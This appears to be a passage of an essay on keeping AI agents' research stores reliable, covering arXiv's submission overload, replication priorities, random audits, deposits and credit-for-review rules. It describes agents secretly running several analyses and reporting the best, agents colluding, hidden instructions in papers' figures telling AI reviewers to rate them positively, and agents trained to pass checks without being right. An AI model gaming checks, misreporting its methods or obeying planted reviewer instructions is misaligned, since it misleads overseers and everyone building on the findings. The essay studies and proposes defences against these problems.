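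arXiv already has too few people for the papers it receives. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, reports a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. The Spanish technology site Xataka says that between 150 and 300 volunteers moderate them, which works out at roughly four to nine papers each per day. The moderators only screen papers and do not review them in depth. One submission had fifty subsections in four pages, some without any text. A moderator can reject such a paper at a glance, but someone still has to look at it.

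On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three awaiting a decision at a time. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. By 23 October, the month's submissions exceeded the total for October 2025, and Contaldi found no visible reduction due to the limit.

One reason is that, although mathematics submissions doubled in a year, about two-thirds of the growth came from more authors, who mostly submitted one or two papers each. At most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers could have exceeded the limit. A store that capped each agent's submissions would probably have the same problem, and operators could also get around the cap by adding more agents.

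Submissions can keep growing because a paper takes so little human time to produce. For Contaldi's own analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote a complete draft in 3.75 hours, with about 60 interactions from him. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. According to Xataka, some researchers are wondering whether it is worth waiting months for a preprint to appear.

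arXiv has also moved some of the checking elsewhere. The Decoder reports that its computer science section now relies on outside peer review to vet review articles and position papers. A store could similarly ask submitters to arrange a replication before entry, but it would have to check that the replicators were independent.

### Choosing by expected reuse

If a store can run only some replications, it could start with the entries that other agents use most. A small number of replications may still leave most uses unchecked, though. The curve that Lewandowsky and Oberauer fitted to citations of psychology papers implies that the most cited 10% of papers receive about 36% of citations, and the top 30% about 69%. If reuse in the running example followed the same curve, 30 replications would cover about a third of all uses, and 91 would cover about two-thirds.

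The chance that an entry is false matters too. An entry with 50 dependent papers and a 36% chance of being false puts 18 papers at risk on average. One with an 86% chance of being false but only five dependent papers puts about four at risk, so the store should check the entry with 50 dependent papers first.

Earlier replications on the same topic can help estimate the chance that an entry in a store is false. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, argue that some fields replicate poorly mainly because few of the effects they search for are real. Forecasts for individual findings could also help. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* recommends assessing which findings are likely to hold up, since direct replication uses scarce resources.

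Reuse is hard to predict when an entry arrives, so the store could require replication only when an agent wants to rely on the entry. That agent would have to replicate the finding, or pay another agent to do so, before using it as a premise. Entries that nobody uses would never need a replication, and no agent would build on an unchecked entry. This seems to me the most attractive arrangement for small studies. Later users should share the cost of the replication, because otherwise the first user would bear all of it.

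### Random audits

Checking only a store's popular entries gives little information about the rest, and agents may get careless where they do not expect a check. Random audits address both problems. In the running example, about 28% of findings would pass a replication if agents kept the best of five analyses, compared with 52% if they followed frozen plans. Replicating around 60 randomly chosen findings would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases.

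Auditing a small share of entries can also deter cheating. Suppose each accepted entry earns an agent one credit. An honest agent earns 125 credits from the 1,000 hypotheses, while one that secretly keeps the best of five analyses earns 304, or 179 more. If the store inspects the logs of 5% of entries and always detects hidden analyses, a fine of 12 credits per case removes the advantage. The store would audit only about 15 of the cheating agent's entries, and the expected fines would total about 182 credits (304 × 0.05 × 12).

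This is much less attractive if audits are unreliable. If they performed like those in Luo and colleagues' test, which flagged 78% of faulty projects and 30% of sound ones, the fine would have to be about 18 credits, and honest agents would lose roughly a quarter of their earnings to false alarms. The store should therefore confirm the fault with a second, more careful check before it imposes a fine. Fining agents whenever a replication fails would also be unfair, because 60 of the honest agent's 125 findings would fail to replicate.

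A fine may also not directly affect an agent's behaviour, since the agent may keep no memory of it. It can still change behaviour if the operator loses computing time, or if developers use the credits to decide which agents to train or copy. Telling an agent about the rule is probably not enough. Asaria and colleagues cite a study of simulated markets in which an enforced governance structure reduced severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a ban written into their prompts brought no reliable improvement.

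Human publishing offers only limited guidance because its penalties are recent and hard to apply. arXiv bans authors whose papers contain obvious mistakes by language models. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted in the blog Economist Writing Every Day, says the ban is largely meant to stop people from repeatedly submitting bad papers. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv can enforce the policy on a large scale.

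Bans are even weaker when an operator can open a new account within seconds. A store could instead require a deposit of credits or computing time with each submission and return it after a set period if no audit finds misconduct. Opening a new account would then bring no advantage, though a large deposit might exclude operators with little money.

### Paying for checks with credits

Several new institutions make agents earn the right to publish by reviewing. In MoltJournal, according to Torres, agents gain publishing credits only for reviews that an editor judges adequate. Otherwise, an agent could earn credits by submitting hundreds of empty reviews. The journal draws its review panels from different model families where possible, and it records every submission, review and decision in a public log.

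The number of credits required for a submission also has to match the number of reviews it needs. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026) describes a journal for human researchers in which each review earns one credit and each submission requires one. Each paper receives three reviews, so reviewers earn three credits for every one spent. In a simulation of two years, unspent credits grew to about 3.7 per member.

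People may keep reviewing out of interest or duty after they have enough credits. If each submission required one credit, agents that review only to publish would stop after one review per submission. A store that wants three reviews per paper would then be two short for each paper, so it should require three credits per submission.

MoltSci, another site for agents' papers, publishes a submission only after five other agents have independently passed it. Such a rule also needs a limit on failed reviews. Without one, a bad paper that each reviewer has a 30% chance of passing would get five passes after about 17 reviews on average.

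Rewards for replications should not depend on the result. Asaria and colleagues' proposal, MACC, rewards agents for submitting results and for reproducing them successfully. Rewarding successful reproduction gives a checker a reason to try several analyses until one agrees with the original. In Research City, agents called skeptics apply for computing time to replicate or refute earlier findings. They receive the time before anyone knows the outcome, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

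Even requests for funding can overwhelm reviewers. One small call in Research City drew close to a hundred proposals, because an agent can write one with almost no effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a limit per laboratory, or a quick screening before full review, but have not settled on one.

Experiments should be able to show which of these rules work. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* suggests giving comparable groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, such as compulsory reviewing for one group and voluntary reviewing for another. The paper recommends measuring productivity and accountability separately, since a rule could improve one and damage the other.

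### When passing the gate becomes the goal

If developers train agents to pass a check, or keep the versions that pass most often, agents may learn to pass it without being right. Waks and Glocker expect any signal from their study contracts to become a new target in this way, but they have not tested whether agents would exploit it. They built a crude score that rewarded long studies, inflated language and fewer random seeds. In five of eight pairs, the faulty version of a study scored at least as high as the sound one. Because they designed the score to be fooled, this shows only that the danger is possible.

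People already exploit AI reviewers. Torres describes a *Retraction Watch* report that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive assessment in the figures of published papers. An agent in training could discover the same trick by accident, and training would reinforce the trick if it raised the acceptance rate.

Selecting agents by their accepted findings can favour bad methods even when the entry check works well. Suppose a store replicates every finding submitted to it, and an operator copies whichever version of an agent gets more findings accepted. A version that freezes its plans gets 65 findings in, while one that keeps the best of five analyses gets 85, because its extra attempts catch more true effects. The operator would copy the second version, although it also produces 219 failed replications, compared with 60 for the first. If each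 accepted finding earned one credit, deducting one-eighth of a credit for each failed replication would make the two versions about equal, and a larger deduction would favour the version that freezes its plans.

Deductions don't help against a flaw that the checker shares. A version that misreads a scoring rule the same way the checker does will pass more often than one that reads it correctly, so the operator will copy the version with the mistake. More replications by the same checker would strengthen this selection. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* makes a related point with a mathematical model in which repeated confirmation does not guarantee that a scientific community reaches the truth.

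The worry predates AI agents. McElreath and Smaldino feared that, without replication, laboratories whose methods inflate false positives would publish more and place more students in new positions, spreading those methods. They later simulated this process. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) and found a coding error that had hidden a brief burst of replication, but the original conclusions still held.

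A store can make its gate harder to learn by changing the sealed data and choosing checkers at random. It also needs some checks whose results never affect an agent's credits or training, such as a small number of random replications by people or by models that no contributor uses. If the share of submissions that pass the gate rises over several months while the pass rate in these replications stays the same, the agents have probably become better at passing the gate without becoming better at research.
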